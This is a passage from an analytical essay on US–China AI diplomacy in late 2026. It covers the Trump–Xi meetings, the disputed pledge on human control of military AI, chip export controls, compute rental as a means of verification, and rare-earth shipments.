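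Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no progress on AI chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise covers a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

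Beijing's official accounts don't confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but neither article mentions a military pledge or an exchange of testing methods. The leaders may have agreed on it in private, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a firmer commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

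| What a state at fault owes | United States in 2026 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct false claims | No public correction | No public correction |
| Offer restraint that can be checked | A military pledge without any checks, by Bessent's account | Has not publicly confirmed that pledge |
| Accept more of the cost | Nothing offered | Nothing offered |
| Show that alternatives failed | Dialogue begun, no proposal on pace | Dialogue begun, no proposal on pace |

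### Two readings of a thin result

A critic of racing can say that the meetings prove acceleration was never the only way. Beijing agreed to talk about AI three times in seven months, and went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after a rule it had condemned. A government determined to win no matter what could easily have used the rule as an excuse to cancel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to analysts, the September summit brought no major breakthroughs but set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

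The other reading is that nobody is going to agree on limits and the danger from the rival is real, since even two leaders who hug each other could produce only an undefined hotline and an unexplained promise. The nuclear pledge of 2024 supports this reading, because so little came of it. So does Bessent's insistence that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

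I think both readings claim too much. The second takes a thin result as evidence that the rival won't accept limits, but that follows only if somebody asked it to, and there is no public sign that anyone did. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington can't refuse to discuss limits and then cite the lack of limits as evidence against China. Beijing has the same problem, because in the readouts Xi asks for human control but offers nothing that an outsider could measure.

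The first reading fails for a similar reason. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, so its agreement is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay to its best models. Talks show that states could have tried an alternative to acceleration, but not that it would have worked. The state pleading necessity usually has to prove it, so this uncertainty counts against that state, which for now is mainly the United States.

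The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A proposal for a joint waiting period on the largest models, with an offer to let the other side check compliance, would settle more than another round of official meeting summaries.

### Would easing the controls repair the fault?

If chip controls are Washington's largest contribution to the race, lifting them seems the natural way to make amends. But according to Rhodium Group, hawks such as Anthropic think strict controls make American restraint possible, so easing them would leave Washington without the means to make amends for its other contributions. Jensen Huang's camp expects chip sales to keep China dependent on American compute.

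Both supporters and opponents of selling China more chips overstate what it would do at present. Bessent says there has been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it can buy, and he takes this as a sign that China wants its own chips. If he is right, easing the controls would neither arm China much nor win much gratitude, and it would come too late to undo their effect on Chinese buyers.

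The distrust may be easier to repair than the chip industry. Washington could limit the stated aim of its controls to military uses and publish the conditions for relaxing them. It could also avoid issuing new controls in the week of a summit, though officials would object that a long warning lets Chinese companies rush chips into foreign data centres before the rule takes effect. None of these steps gives China any compute, and a rival could exploit them only by claiming that Washington had admitted the controls were unjustified.

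If Washington does want to give something more valuable, renting compute is safer than selling chips. Under the deals with Beijing that Rhodium Group modelled, Chinese companies would rent from the big American cloud providers. A provider can measure how much compute a customer uses, which would help with verification, and can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement, whereas a sold chip keeps working whatever its owner does. But Washington couldn't take back a model that a Chinese company had already trained, and Beijing would probably regard the arrangement as dependence and surveillance. Renting makes sense only if China, in exchange, accepts limits that the providers' usage records could confirm.

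China could also repair some of its own contribution by restoring shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals. The White House said in September that the two countries were still working to bring these shipments back to appropriate levels. Because rare earths are also used in missiles, Beijing would be taking the same kind of risk that it wants Washington to take with chips.
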